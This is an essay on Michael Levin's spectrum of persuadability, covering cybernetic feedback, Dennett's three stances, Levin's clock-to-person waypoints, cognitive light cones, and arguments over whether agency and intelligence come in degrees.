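# The spectrum of persuadability: whether agency and intelligence come in degrees, and how to interact with different systems

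## Machines with goals and three ways of predicting them

The spectrum of persuadability is the biologist Michael Levin's ordering of systems by the kind of method that best changes what they do, from clocks, which need rewiring, to people, who respond to argument. It raises two questions. The first is whether agency (the capacity to act towards goals) and intelligence (roughly, skill at reaching them) come in degrees, or whether a system must meet some condition, such as being alive, to have either. The second is whether there is one right way to deal with a given system, or several, depending on who is dealing with it and why.

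Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, answers both. Words like "machine" and "intelligent" mark stretches of a continuum, on this view, and the right tools depend on the job: an orthopaedic surgeon does well to treat a body as a mechanism, and a psychotherapist who did the same would be a bad one. Neither answer is common ground. Both lean on older work, though, and the dispute is hard to follow without it. In the 1940s a small group of scientists and engineers found a plain mechanical sense in which a machine can have a goal. Then in 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a complicated machine will do, only one of which treats it as having beliefs and desires. (The two lines later met. Levin and Dennett, in *Cognition all the way down*, told biologists to catch up with the engineers, who had been building mechanisms with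 purposes for decades.)

### What a thermostat has and a clock lacks

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees on a cold evening. That number is the setpoint, the stored target value that the device works to reach. From there the same four steps repeat:

1. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, say 17 degrees.
2. The thermostat compares the reading with the setpoint. The room is three degrees short.
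3. The shortfall closes a switch and the boiler comes on, which warms the air around the sensor.
4. When the reading reaches 20 the shortfall is gone, the switch opens and the boiler stops. The room cools, and the cycle starts again.

Engineers call this negative feedback, because the action opposes the error. A University of Houston essay on the mathematician Norbert Wiener illustrates it with a steersman who sees the boat pointing a little to the right of the wharf and turns it left, then corrects again after overshooting. Wiener named the field of cybernetics after the Greek word for steersman.

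Macmillan's *A Thermostat Regulates Temperature* explains that the boiler responds to the difference between room temperature and setpoint, whatever caused it. An open window and a hard frost get the same correction. Most household thermostats run the heating at full capacity until the room reaches the target and then shut it off, so turning the dial up to 25 will not get the room to 20 any sooner.

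A wind-up clock has no end state that it works towards, although its maker built it for a purpose. A spring drives the gears and the gears move the hands in an orderly way, but no part of the clock compares the hands with the correct time. If the clock loses five minutes a day, it keeps losing them until a person notices.

Some clocks complicate the contrast. *The Things We Do*, a book that covers the history of feedback devices, describes an ancient water clock built by Ktesibios. To get a steady flow, he kept the water in the vessel at a constant level, much as a toilet cistern does. The clock therefore contained a feedback loop with the water level as its setpoint, but it had no means of checking the time. So whether a device "has a goal" can depend on which part of it, and which quantity, we consider.

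### A classification that ignores what things are made of

The contrast between the clock and the self-correcting machine comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict, from tracking data, where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

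They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed studying any object only by its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition covers nearly everything, so they split behaviour into two classes, then split one of those classes in two, and continued in the same way.

| Class of behaviour | What marks it | Example |
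|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object supplies none of the energy | A thrown object; a bird soaring on the wind |
| Active, without purpose | The object supplies the energy but heads for no final state | A wind-up clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | It heads for a goal, but no signal from the goal alters the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | Signals from the goal keep correcting the movement, which follows the goal's present position | An amoeba following the source it reacts to |
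| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The movement heads for where the goal is going to be | A cat cutting off a running mouse |

A goal here is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A thermostat with its boiler belongs in the fourth row. Predictions also have orders. The cat has to predict only the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the stone's path as well as the target's. Using a bow or a sling takes a higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that humans might differ from other mammals partly in how many orders of prediction they can manage.

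Psych Web's *Negative feedback* holds that all goal-pursuing systems use negative feedback. The 1943 essay makes nearly the same claim, but it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour that uses none, such as a snake's strike at a frog. The two claims can be reconciled by separating what happens before the strike from what happens during it. The snake must get some signal from the frog before it strikes, but the strike is too fast for a new signal to travel from eye to muscle and change it midway.

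Feedback also fails in a characteristic way, with each correction overshooting further than the last. Suppose a machine steering towards a moving light overshoots badly. The error is now larger and on the other side, so the machine corrects more strongly and swings ever more widely until it misses. People with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, do something very similar when asked to lift a glass of water. The hand swings further as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues, whose classification covered machines and animals alike, suggested from this similarity that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

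The 1943 scheme offers less support than it may seem to for the view that agency comes in degrees. Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in machines and organisms, and that no qualitative difference between the two had appeared "so far". Thermostats and cats therefore fit in one scheme, but it is a tree of yes-or-no divisions, and only the orders of prediction at its far end can be counted upwards. Levin later redrew it as a single row from passive matter to human self-reflection, a further step that needs its own defence. Rosenblueth and colleagues also acknowledged that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and that others would have served. They defined "purposeful" behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which they admitted was vague and which leaves open who is interpreting.

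### One chess computer, predicted three ways

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, focuses on the person interpreting a system. He imagines someone playing chess against a computer and wanting to predict its next move. The player can do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances.

A player taking the physical stance predicts the computer's reply by tracing the energy of the keystroke through every component of the machine until type strikes paper. This would work in principle, but there are too many physical variables to calculate, and nobody predicts chess moves this way. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks, because only it can predict a malfunction. The computer will not answer if it has no power or is full of flood water, and knowledge of chess or programming doesn't help predict this.

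A player who takes the design stance predicts the machine's moves by getting hold of the program and following its instructions by hand. The player needs to know what each part is for, but not what the switches are made of, and can choose how finely to divide the machine, whether into strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors. People take this stance towards an alarm clock whenever they trust it to ring at the hour on the dial without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The stance requires knowing the design, and by 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs had grown too complex for even their designers to predict this way. It also fails when the object stops working as designed. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium, whose behaviour has to be predicted from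 physics.

The third way to predict the machine is the intentional stance. The player assumes that the machine works and is well designed, then asks what the most rational move would be, given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information (the position on the board, and perhaps the opponent's known tendency to trade knights for bishops). The player predicts that the machine will leave the knight alone because it "knows" that taking the knight loses a rook. This method requires knowledge of chess but not of engineering, and it usually produces a shortlist rather than a single move. A typical position offers a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are reasonable.

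These predictions take the least work of the three kinds and are the most likely to fail. They fail if the player has misjudged the machine's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the program has a flaw, because the player assumes it is well designed. They also fail if the player is worse at chess than the machine. In 1971 Dennett could call this stance a man's best hope of winning, but since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even the strongest human players have been worse than the best machines. They can still predict that the machine will not throw away its queen and that it will probably win, but they can't reliably predict how.

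Saying that the computer moved its bishop because it wanted to protect its king is also incomplete as an explanation, because it assumes intelligence without saying what produces it. Dennett calls this taking out "a loan of intelligence". The theorist still has to show how parts with less intelligence, and finally parts with none, produce the intelligence that was assumed.

Which stance is correct? For Dennett in 1971 the choice is practical, and no stance is right or wrong in itself. The machine's opponent takes the intentional stance, the person redesigning it the design stance, and the repairman the physical stance, and one person can switch between them without contradiction. (By 1981 he was stressing that the choice is free but that whether a stance succeeds is an objective fact.)

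However, a stance that anyone can adopt towards anything would be worth very little. Dennett points out that one can easily describe a lectern in a lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

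The thermostat is harder to place. Dennett grants it about half a dozen "beliefs" (the room is too cold, the boiler is on), though he calls it as degenerate a case as could hold anyone's attention. If it had more senses and could do more things, what it "believes" would become steadily more specific. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett is sympathetic to Dennett but objects to granting it beliefs. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he argues that a single mechanism lies behind everything the thermostat does that might call for talk of wanting and believing, so a person who knows the mechanism learns nothing more from the talk. An animal, by contrast, looks for food in many ways, set off by different sensory inputs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett doubts that physiology would ever show what those behaviours have in common, which is that they are all aimed at getting food.

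This is a good test, and it clearly excludes the thermostat. It is less clear whether it draws a line anywhere else, because a device can have any number of separate mechanisms serving one goal.

All three stances are ways of predicting a system, but being able to predict a system doesn't mean knowing how to change it. In a passage that appeared in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), Dennett remarked that human chess players often try to intimidate or embarrass each other, and that computers are impervious to this. A player may predict both kinds of opponent equally well with the intentional stance, yet be able to intimidate only the human.

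### Agency, intelligence and consciousness

Arguments about whether a machine "has a mind" tend to conflate three things. A thermostat has agency in the thin 1940s sense that it acts towards a goal, but it has next to no intelligence. When someone leaves a window open, it can only burn more fuel, whereas a person would shut the window. A chess computer has enormous skill, but only in pursuing one narrow goal.

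In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) defines intelligence as how competently a system finds its way towards the states it favours without getting stuck at second-best ones. Intelligence comes in degrees under this definition, so the dispute over whether it does is partly about how to define the word. Which systems have goals of their own is a question about agency, which the definition can't settle.

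The dispute over degrees concerns agency and intelligence, and consciousness is a separate question. Someone could accept that a thermostat has a goal, in the full mechanical sense, and be quite sure that it feels nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers asks why physical processing should give rise to an inner life at all, and neither a feedback diagram nor a run of successful predictions explains this. Dennett deliberately separated consciousness from goals in 1971, writing that it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious. Levin also mostly sets consciousness aside, although he thinks that sentience is at bottom tied to goal-directed activity.

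## Levin's proposal: order systems by what it takes to change them

Dennett's three stances are ways of predicting a system, while Levin's spectrum also covers changing it. The spectrum orders systems by their persuadability, which Levin defines in his 2022 paper as the "type of conceptual and practical tools that are optimal to rationally modify" a system's behaviour. There he calls the spectrum the axis of persuadability and describes it as a close relative of the intentional stance that makes the engineering explicit.

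The word "persuadability" suggests conversation, and in November 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Levin who was persuading whom, and of what. Levin's answer, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, draws on regenerative medicine, where the practical problem is getting living tissue to do something it isn't doing. Someone who wants a patient's cells to regrow a limb could try to manage every molecular event, manage only the signals that reach the stem cells, or find a high-level prompt that starts the cells building a limb and leaves the details to them. Levin thinks that most of his colleagues would dismiss the third option, and that nobody can know whether it works without trying it.

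### Four waypoints

Levin illustrates the spectrum with a mechanical clock, a thermostat, a dog and a group of people arguing. He means these as samples from a continuum, with many other systems in between.

| System | Interaction method | What the intervener has to know | What the system does for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rewire it | A great deal about how the parts work | Runs as its parts dictate |
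| Thermostat | Reset its goal | How to read and rewrite the setpoint | Reaches the new setpoint and holds it |
| Dog | Reward and punish it | What the animal likes and dislikes | Links its behaviour to the outcome and changes its own habits |
| Person | Give reasons | What the person values and would accept as a reason | Weighs the argument, changes plans and finds the means |

With each row, the person making the change supplies less of the detail and the system supplies more. A person who resets a thermostat doesn't need to know how the boiler works. Levin pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people have trained dogs and horses for thousands of years without knowing any neuroscience. He added that he could make himself understood with a few words, without managing the synaptic proteins in Fridman's brain, because the brain took care of its own chemistry.

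To belong in the last row, Levin says, a system has to understand arguments and be moved by them, whereas a simpler system is only triggered by signals. A few words can then have effects out of proportion to the energy they carry. The effects can be harmful, and Levin mentions sceptical or existential arguments that leave a person depressed or even suicidal. He also sees a benefit in the same openness, because it lets people change their own habits of thought through long practice, which he regards as a kind of free will.

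### Starting an hour earlier

Suppose someone wants each of the four to start at six in the morning instead of seven.

The musical clock plays its tune at seven because a pin on a turning wheel trips a lever at that hour. To make it play at six, somebody has to open the case, find the right wheel and move the pin forward, by 30 degrees if the wheel turns once in twelve hours. If the angle is wrong, the tune will play at the wrong time every day until somebody opens the case again and corrects it.

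The heating timer is the kind that aims to have the house at 20 degrees by seven. Its owner changes the seven to a six and goes to bed. On a frosty morning the boiler comes on well before six, and on a mild one only a little before. The owner doesn't have to know anything about the boiler, the insulation or the weather, because the timer makes the adjustment. (A cheaper timer that simply closes a switch at seven compares nothing with a target. It is nearer to the clock, even though it has a convenient dial.)

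The dog gets up at seven for its walk, and it has no dial that its owner can set to six. Instead, the owner gets up at six, calls the dog, gives it some sausage at the door and takes it out. After enough mornings like this, the dog is waiting at six. The owner has to know that the dog likes sausage and that the reward should follow promptly, but not where in the brain the habit sits or how it changes. The dog doesn't know why the time changed, so it will also be at the door at six on Sunday.

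The person works in a bakery. Her manager tells her that the flour now arrives at a quarter past six and that somebody has to sign for it. She sets her alarm, goes to bed earlier and looks up the buses without the manager having to arrange any of it. Because the manager told her the reason for the early start, she will probably ask whether she still needs to come in at six if the delivery later moves to eight. The dog could not have worked out such an exception from the sausage.

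The manager could also have used the dog's method and paid a bonus for every early start, but there is some evidence that the effect would have lasted less well. *Self-determination theory*, a psychological theory of motivation, distinguishes behaviour that rests on goals a person endorses from behaviour that depends on outside rewards or pressure. *From Prediction to Interaction*, a paper on software for preventive health, reports that the endorsed kind is generally more strongly associated with persistence once outside support stops. This is only an association, and it may not carry over from health habits to bakery shifts. Still, it suggests that reasons can sustain people's behaviour better than rewards can, and Levin needs some such difference if the human waypoint is to be distinct from the dog's.

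### The rule for placing a system

The four cases were easy to sort because everyone already knows what clocks and people are like. To place an unfamiliar system, Levin proposes trying several ways of dealing with it and comparing how much prediction and control each yields relative to the effort and knowledge it requires. The most efficient way determines where the system belongs on the spectrum. Its place doesn't depend on what it is made of or whether it evolved or was manufactured.

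The rule turns a claim about a system's agency into a claim about which tools work on it. Levin (2025), in *Against Mind-blindness*, a talk to a summer school, said that anyone who credits a system with some degree of agency is proposing a set of tools for it, and that everybody can then see how well those tools work. He rejects both "just a chemical reaction" and "a spirit under every rock" because people say them without running a test. When Fridman brought up large-scale systems, Levin said he could not place the weather, for example, on the spectrum. He said nobody has tested whether a hurricane habituates, meaning that it responds less and less to a repeated stimulus.

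Levin gives no units for either side of the ratio, so we can use it to choose between methods only when one gives at least as much control for far less work. In his best example, someone wants a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An experimenter who treats the bird as a mechanism has to connect to individual neurons, read off what the bird is seeing, sort the videos correctly, and then drive other neurons so that the bird walks to a button and presses it. Levin thinks this may be possible someday, though not in our lifetimes. The alternative is to train the pigeon, which takes food, a button and patience but no new neuroscience. He cites work by Qadri and Cook in which pigeons learned the task through training.

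Underestimating a system can therefore keep people from using methods that would work on it. Someone who had decided in advance that pigeons are simple machines would have kept waiting for neuroscience to explain their brains instead of training them.

The thermos flask illustrates the opposite error. It keeps hot drinks hot and cold drinks cold, but Levin declines to say that it knows which to do, because basic thermodynamics explains the flask, and helps people build a better one, at least as well as any theory of what it knows. An engineer who wants soup to stay hot for longer improves the vacuum. Like Dennett's story about the lectern that wants to stay where it is, talk of the flask's knowledge fits the facts but gives nobody any more control over them.

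Levin thinks that scientists commit the first error much more than the second. He calls their fear of crediting systems with too much agency "teleophobia", and he says that cases where people attribute a human-level mind to something simple are very rare and trivial. But on the same page he remarks that humans readily attribute agency to the things around them, so they presumably get it wrong fairly often. His complaint is more convincing about molecular biologists than about people in general.

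The scale also has a problem at the bottom. In the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Levin grants even a bowling ball a minimal goal because it rolls downhill without help. He compares this to building a roller coaster, where the engineer has to get the car up the hill but can leave it to come down by itself. By this standard the thermos has a goal too, since it keeps the soup warm when nobody is there. But gravity already explains the car's descent, so talk of goals gives the engineer nothing more, which was also the objection to saying that the thermos knows something. Levin could reply that "has a tiny goal" claims much less than "knows", but it still makes no difference to what anyone does with a bowling ball, and his own rule was supposed to count only differences of that kind.

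### When the other side can answer back

Levin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that, towards the human end of the spectrum, anyone who hopes to persuade must also be willing to be persuaded. A molecular biologist, by contrast, can alter a cell without being changed in the process. Levin calls this two-way openness "mutual vulnerable knowing", a phrase he borrows from Richard Watson, and extends it to dogs and perhaps even to cells. For example, an owner who gets up at six to train a dog also forms new habits.

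Suppose the bakery manager explains about the flour, and the baker answers that the first bus doesn't arrive until twenty past six. The manager, who had planned to change the baker's hours, might then phone the supplier to change the delivery instead. Setting a heating timer could not lead to this, because the timer can't tell its owner that six o'clock is a bad idea.

Fridman drew a stronger conclusion, that anyone who wants to persuade an intelligent being must also be persuadable, and more so the closer the two are in intelligence. Levin called the point very important and said that tools have to match what they are meant to find. Fridman's version looks too strong as a claim about what works, because confidence tricksters change people's minds without being open to changing their own. A narrower claim seems right, that a person who gives a reason gives the listener something to examine,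 and the listener may answer with a better one. An honest persuader then has to take that answer seriously, while a dishonest one can try another way to persuade the listener.

This matters for the placing rule, which counts only prediction and control. The rule can show that reasons work better than rewards on a certain person, but not that the one giving the reasons ought to listen to the reply, unless listening increases control. Levin wants more than control at this end of the spectrum. The Levin Lab describes a shift there from prediction and control to a relationship in which one lets another mind change one's own, and says that its work on the spectrum has so far concentrated on the other end. His account of two-way persuasion therefore rests mostly on everyday experience and very little on his experiments. That is no reason to doubt the account, but it does mean that the account doesn't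 follow from the engineering rule that places the clock and the pigeon.

### The largest goal a system can pursue

Fridman also asked whether "persuadable" is just another word for "intelligent". Levin answered that the two are correlated, and that the *cognitive light cone* grows along the spectrum. This is his term for the size, in space and time, of the largest goal that a system can actively pursue. In physics, a light cone contains the events that a signal travelling no faster than light could connect to a given event. Levin borrows the idea of drawing space and time in one diagram, with a boundary around what is within reach.

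*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) sets out how to draw a self's boundary as a shape on a diagram. Space runs across the diagram and time runs upwards, with the present in the middle. An individual's memory determines how far the shape extends down into the past, and its ability to predict determines how far it extends up into the future. Anything with goals, whether evolved or built, has a shape on the same diagram.

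On the podcast, Levin illustrates the scale with examples. A system whose goals all concern the sugar within 10 or 20 microns, with a memory of 20 minutes and perhaps five minutes of foresight, is probably a bacterium. One that can care about what happens within a few hundred yards, but never about what happens three weeks from now two towns away, might be a dog. One that worries about what financial markets will do long after it dies is probably human. He also imagines a being that could care about every living thing on the planet in proportion to the numbers involved. He says ordinary people can't do this, since hearing that a disaster struck 10,000 people doesn't affect them a thousand times more than hearing that it struck ten.

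A group can have a larger cone than any of its members. In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin contrasted the goals of a single cell, such as regulating its acidity and metabolism, with those of the cells in a salamander's limb. If the salamander loses the limb, the cells regrow the correct limb and then stop. He argues that no individual cell can store what a whole limb is like, so the goal has to belong to the collective.

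The cone measures the size of a system's goals, not the range of its senses. The James Webb Space Telescope can detect galaxies, but Levin doesn't credit it with goals of that size. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* makes a similar separation, with one cone for the physical states that an agent could come to occupy and another for what it can care about. In 2019 Levin drew the boundary around the region in which an individual can take measurements and act, and tied it to sensory and motor equipment. By 2022 he was saying that the diagram shows only the scale of the events that the agent cares about and works to change, not the range of its sensing or action. The later version handles the telescope correctly, but a system's goals, unlike a sensor's range, can't be looked up on a data sheet.

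Fridman asked why we shouldn't say that human civilisation was the goal of bacteria, since they played a part in the history that led to it. Levin's answer is to put a barrier between the system and its supposed goal and see what it does. One could, in principle, block bacteria from becoming more complex. If they looked for ways round the block, the idea would have some support. If they carried on as before so long as their metabolic needs were met, their goals were metabolic. Levin concedes that this experiment would be impractical and very expensive, but the principle is sound, and it makes claims about a system's light cone testable.

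It is less certain that the cone grows in step with the four waypoints. The automatic controls of a large electricity grid hold its frequency steady across much of a continent, and engineers change the target by changing a number, as they would with a thermostat. That goal covers a far larger area than any dog's. Levin could fairly reply that the controls correct from moment to moment, so their cone is very wide in space but very short in time. In that case neither the dog's cone nor the grid's contains the other, so neither is simply larger. Levin himself warns that the degree of a system's cognition is shorthand for the shape and size of many capacities, not a single parameter. The waypoints and the cones can be correlated, as he told Fridman, but they can't be the same ordering.

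### Does the order hold?

Levin's 2022 definition of persuadability concerns the kind of tool needed to change a system, not how quickly the system changes. On the podcast he describes persuadability as rising from left to right, and explains that he means systems become more reprogrammable and able to do more that is new. A thermostat therefore ranks below a stubborn man, although the everyday sense of the word would suggest the reverse. The thermostat responds immediately to a change in one number but can't be made to do anything else, while the man could in principle take up the cello, change his religion or move abroad, even if he resists for forty years.

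The drawing of the spectrum also has arrows indicating that the effort needed to influence a system, and the knowledge needed of its mechanism, fall from left to right. The claim about effort is plausible as a comparison between methods of changing the same system. Convincing the stubborn man is hard, but producing the same change of mind by adjusting his neurons would be much harder. As a comparison between different systems, the claim is false, because turning a dial is easier than winning an argument with almost anyone. The placing rule needs only the comparison between methods, so it still holds, and the arrow for effort is best read as making that comparison too.

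Another difficulty is that a system further along the spectrum evidently still responds to the earlier methods as well as to new ones. Coffee may get the baker working at six more reliably than persuasion would, a general anaesthetic works on people who can also be reasoned with, and in Levin's own example, orthopaedic surgeons use hammers and screws on people. A single treatment can also combine methods. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) recounts a conversation in which Levin observed that even orthopaedic surgery relies on the body's self-organising processes for healing.

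A person's place on the spectrum is unclear if screws are best for the leg and reasons are best for the timetable. *Ensoul* (2023), a framework for building very low-power self-organising systems that borrows Levin's axis, recommends defining the position separately for each goal. This is sensible in practice, but it gives a person many positions. The Levin Lab's definition would give them only one, because it sets a system's level of cognition at the highest level that is *helpful* to attribute to it when predicting, controlling or communicating with it. A person then sits at the far right because some changes are best made with reasons, even if many others are best made with pills. But the lab also equates this level with that of the *most efficient* model, and the two differ in an operating theatre, where the most efficient model of the leg is mechanical. Efficiency ranks ways of doing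 a particular job, and the ranking varies with the job and with who is doing it. Levin's four waypoints therefore make most sense as a ranking of systems by the highest helpful level.

The claim about knowledge also needs qualifying. An arguer needs to know less about mechanism than a clockmaker does, but the bakery manager drew on a language, an understanding of jobs and deliveries, and some idea of what her employee cares about. A child takes years to acquire all this. It seems effortless to the manager because she learned it long ago and uses it every day. A visitor who didn't share the language would find the heating timer much easier to deal with, partly because a manufacturer fitted it with a display and buttons. Without them, its owner would have to open the case. Levin's rule doesn't specify whether "knowledge" includes what the intervener already has. If it includes only what must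 be learned for the task at hand, people need little knowledge to reason with each other.

Even a persuader with all this knowledge can't be sure that reasons will persuade someone. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* reviews several psychological models of how persuasion succeeds. In the *elaboration likelihood model*, people process a message with more or less effort, depending on how motivated and able they are. When they make more effort, they weigh the arguments. Otherwise they rely on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. In the *heuristic-systematic model*, people can do both at once. Levin reserved the human waypoint for systems that arguments can move, as opposed to systems that signals merely trigger. A tired shopper who buys a toothpaste because the man in the advertisement wears a white coat doesn't meet that condition,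 although the same shopper might meet it the next morning, when rested and reading the label.

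## Does the lack of a sharp line show that agency comes in degrees?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin said he doesn't believe in a line between things with minds and things without them. His three arguments for this draw on gradual change, hybrids, and the way people use words like "adult". In each, he concludes from the lack of a boundary that cognition, and agency with it, comes in degrees, but that step needs more support than he gives it.

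### Three arguments against a line

The argument from gradual change, as Levin gives it in his 2022 paper, runs roughly like this:

1. A long series of small changes links every thinking creature to much simpler ancestors, and every adult grew from a single cell in the same gradual way.
2. No parents without any cognition had offspring that suddenly possessed it, and no embryo acquired it from one moment to the next.
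3. So no line separates creatures with true cognition from creatures without it, and cognition comes in degrees.

The Levin Lab presents this as a dilemma about single cells. If a single-celled organism has goals, then a small bag of chemical networks can have goals. If it doesn't, then the fertilised egg that each of us once was had none either, and we have to explain when our goals appeared.

Someone might accept all this about animals and still draw a line between living things and machines. The hybrid argument is aimed at that position:

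1. Take any two systems, one that supposedly has real preferences and one that supposedly has none. Engineers can build forms in between.
2. No particular proportion of living to engineered parts is the one at which real preferences appear.
3. So no line separates the two systems.

Levin imagines a human brain with electrodes and a chip that drives assistive devices, which he counts as 95% human and 5% robotic. He also imagines a robot with some cultured human brain cells that help it perform, which he counts as 5% human and 95% robotic. Researchers have already connected animal brains to robots in place of their usual bodies, and a plate of neurons has learned to fly a flight simulator. Levin writes that no quantity of living cells could push a system over the line "because there is no such line", then adds in brackets the much weaker claim that at least nobody has proposed a convincing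 one.

The adulthood argument is an induction from familiar cases. The law makes people adults at 18 because courts need a rule, although nothing special happens on that birthday. Levin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that car rental companies have a better figure, about 25, because they look at accident statistics. He thinks "neuron" is a similar word, since neurons develop gradually out of other cells and most cells in the body do what neurons do. He says that whenever people offer him a sharp boundary as a counterexample, a closer look reveals steps in between. He infers that the boundary around minds is also a convenience.

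He objects that the word "adult" hides the interesting part, which is how judgment and responsibility grow between the egg and the grown person, though he doesn't deny that babies differ from adults.

However, the car rental example supports less than Levin wants. A cut-off of 25 can be better than a cut-off of 18 only if there is a real change for both to approximate, in this case a fall in the risk of accidents. The induction also has exceptions. Carbon has six protons and nitrogen has seven, and there is no element between them. Levin could fairly reply that embryos and species don't change in discrete steps like this, but then his argument rests mostly on what we know about embryos and species, and very little on the example of adulthood.

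### Heaps, pregnancies and ice

The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap, has the same structure as the argument from gradual change. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap. Applying that rule repeatedly leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap either. The rule also works backwards. If a million grains are a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

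The same reasoning, applied to generations instead of grains, seems to prove that nobody has a mind if we start from a bacterium, or that bacteria have minds like ours if we start from a person. Levin accepts neither conclusion. He says that major differences in cognition exist, and he avoids the paradox by asking how much of a mind something has instead of whether it has one.

That is one way out, but philosophers have worked out several:

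- Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that some exact number of grains does make a heap and that we can't find out which.
- Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that we could sharpen the word "heap" in many acceptable ways. Every sharpening puts a boundary somewhere, so it is true that there is a boundary, but no one place is the boundary on all of them.
- Degree theorists hold that "this is a heap" becomes slightly more true with each grain. Each step of the paradox is then very nearly true, and the small shortfalls add up.

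None of the three theories accepts without qualification that one grain never makes the difference, and all three keep the clear cases clear. Only the degree theorists offer something close to the degrees of agency Levin wants, but theirs are degrees of *truth*, which are different from amounts of the property itself. "He is tall" is completely true of a man who is 2 metres tall and of one who is 2.1 metres tall, although the second man is taller.

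A boundary can be blurred even when the difference across it is one of kind. For example, fertilisation and implantation take days, and there is no exact second at which a woman becomes pregnant. Yet she is no more pregnant in the fifth month than in the third. If agency were like this, the first agents would have had ancestors that nobody could classify, but a dog would still simply be an agent and a stone would not.

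Gradual causes can also have abrupt effects. If you steadily cool a bucket of water, it stays liquid until it reaches zero degrees Celsius, then starts to turn solid. Levin would point out that freezing takes time, and that a half-frozen bucket contains both ice and water, but it isn't full of a substance halfway between the two. A process can have intermediate stages even if the property it changes has no intermediate values. Similarly, an embryo's nervous system could in principle assemble over weeks but begin to work as a whole quite quickly.

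Whether agency arises abruptly during development is a question for embryologists. Levin is more careful on this point than his slogans suggest. In 2022 he wrote that nobody has shown the transitions between kinds of mind to be binary, or rapid compared with the lifetime of an agent. He also told Fridman that some innovations let living things scale up in an amazing way. These statements allow for an abrupt transition, as when water freezes, if someone finds evidence of one.

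Nobody can name the first creature with a mind. This rules out a threshold view that needs an exact boundary between one generation and the next, but it is compatible with a threshold view that allows a border zone, so it doesn't show that agency comes in degrees. To show that, a gradualist needs evidence that the cases in the middle have some of what the clear cases have, not just that we hesitate over how to classify them.

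Levin has evidence of this kind, and it is better than any of the three arguments. He mentions a possible system that can form memories through habituation and its opposite, sensitisation, but can't learn to associate one thing with another. Such a system has part of a dog's ability to learn, so it is an intermediate case whatever we call it.

A quantity can come in degrees and still be zero for some things. People speak French with varying fluency, for example, but a stone speaks none. Similarly, the function max(0, *x* − *c*) is exactly zero until *x* reaches *c* and then rises without a jump. So even if goal-directedness increases gradually, that doesn't support the Levin Lab's claim that a bowling ball's goal-directedness is tiny but not zero, and the claim needs a separate argument.

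### Cells are not planks

The hybrid argument resembles a well-known thought experiment from 1988, in which the computer scientist Hans Moravec imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. Chalmers reasoned in the same way in 1995. On this reasoning, if the mind survives each replacement, it survives them all, so it depends on what its parts do rather than what they are made of. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth* (2026), thinks this reasoning fails at the outset.

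Jaeger compares it with the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing its planks as they rotted. A new plank does exactly what the old one did, because its shape and position determine its function. The shipwrights can also do the work in dry dock and relaunch the ship afterwards. Jaeger argues that neither condition holds for a brain.

A neuron's behavior depends on its surroundings and history. It keeps itself alive, exchanges signals with cells that aren't neurons, and responds to a changing mixture of chemicals. Jaeger holds that nobody could list all its possible functions in advance, even in principle, so nobody could know that a replacement device would perform them all. Moravec and Chalmers avoid this problem only by assuming that a neuron contributes nothing but nerve impulses, which is part of what they need to prove.

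A surgeon would have to make each swap while the brain was running, and each would take some time. Cells are also separate units, however many there are. Jaeger concludes that we can't rule out the loss of life or mind at one definite point in the series, and that we could find out only by doing the experiment.

He is arguing against Moravec and Chalmers, who need the machine at the end of the series to have the mind of the person at the beginning. Levin's argument requires only a series of working mixtures in which nobody can find the line. His robot with a few human neurons doesn't have to match anybody's brain, so the difference between cells and planks doesn't affect his argument.

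The missing dry dock is more of a problem, because if a mind could fail at one particular swap, the series would contain a jump. Levin's claim that engineers can produce a smooth series between any two forms is still a prediction. Engineers have built scattered examples, but no one has gone from a person to a robot by small steps and checked each one.

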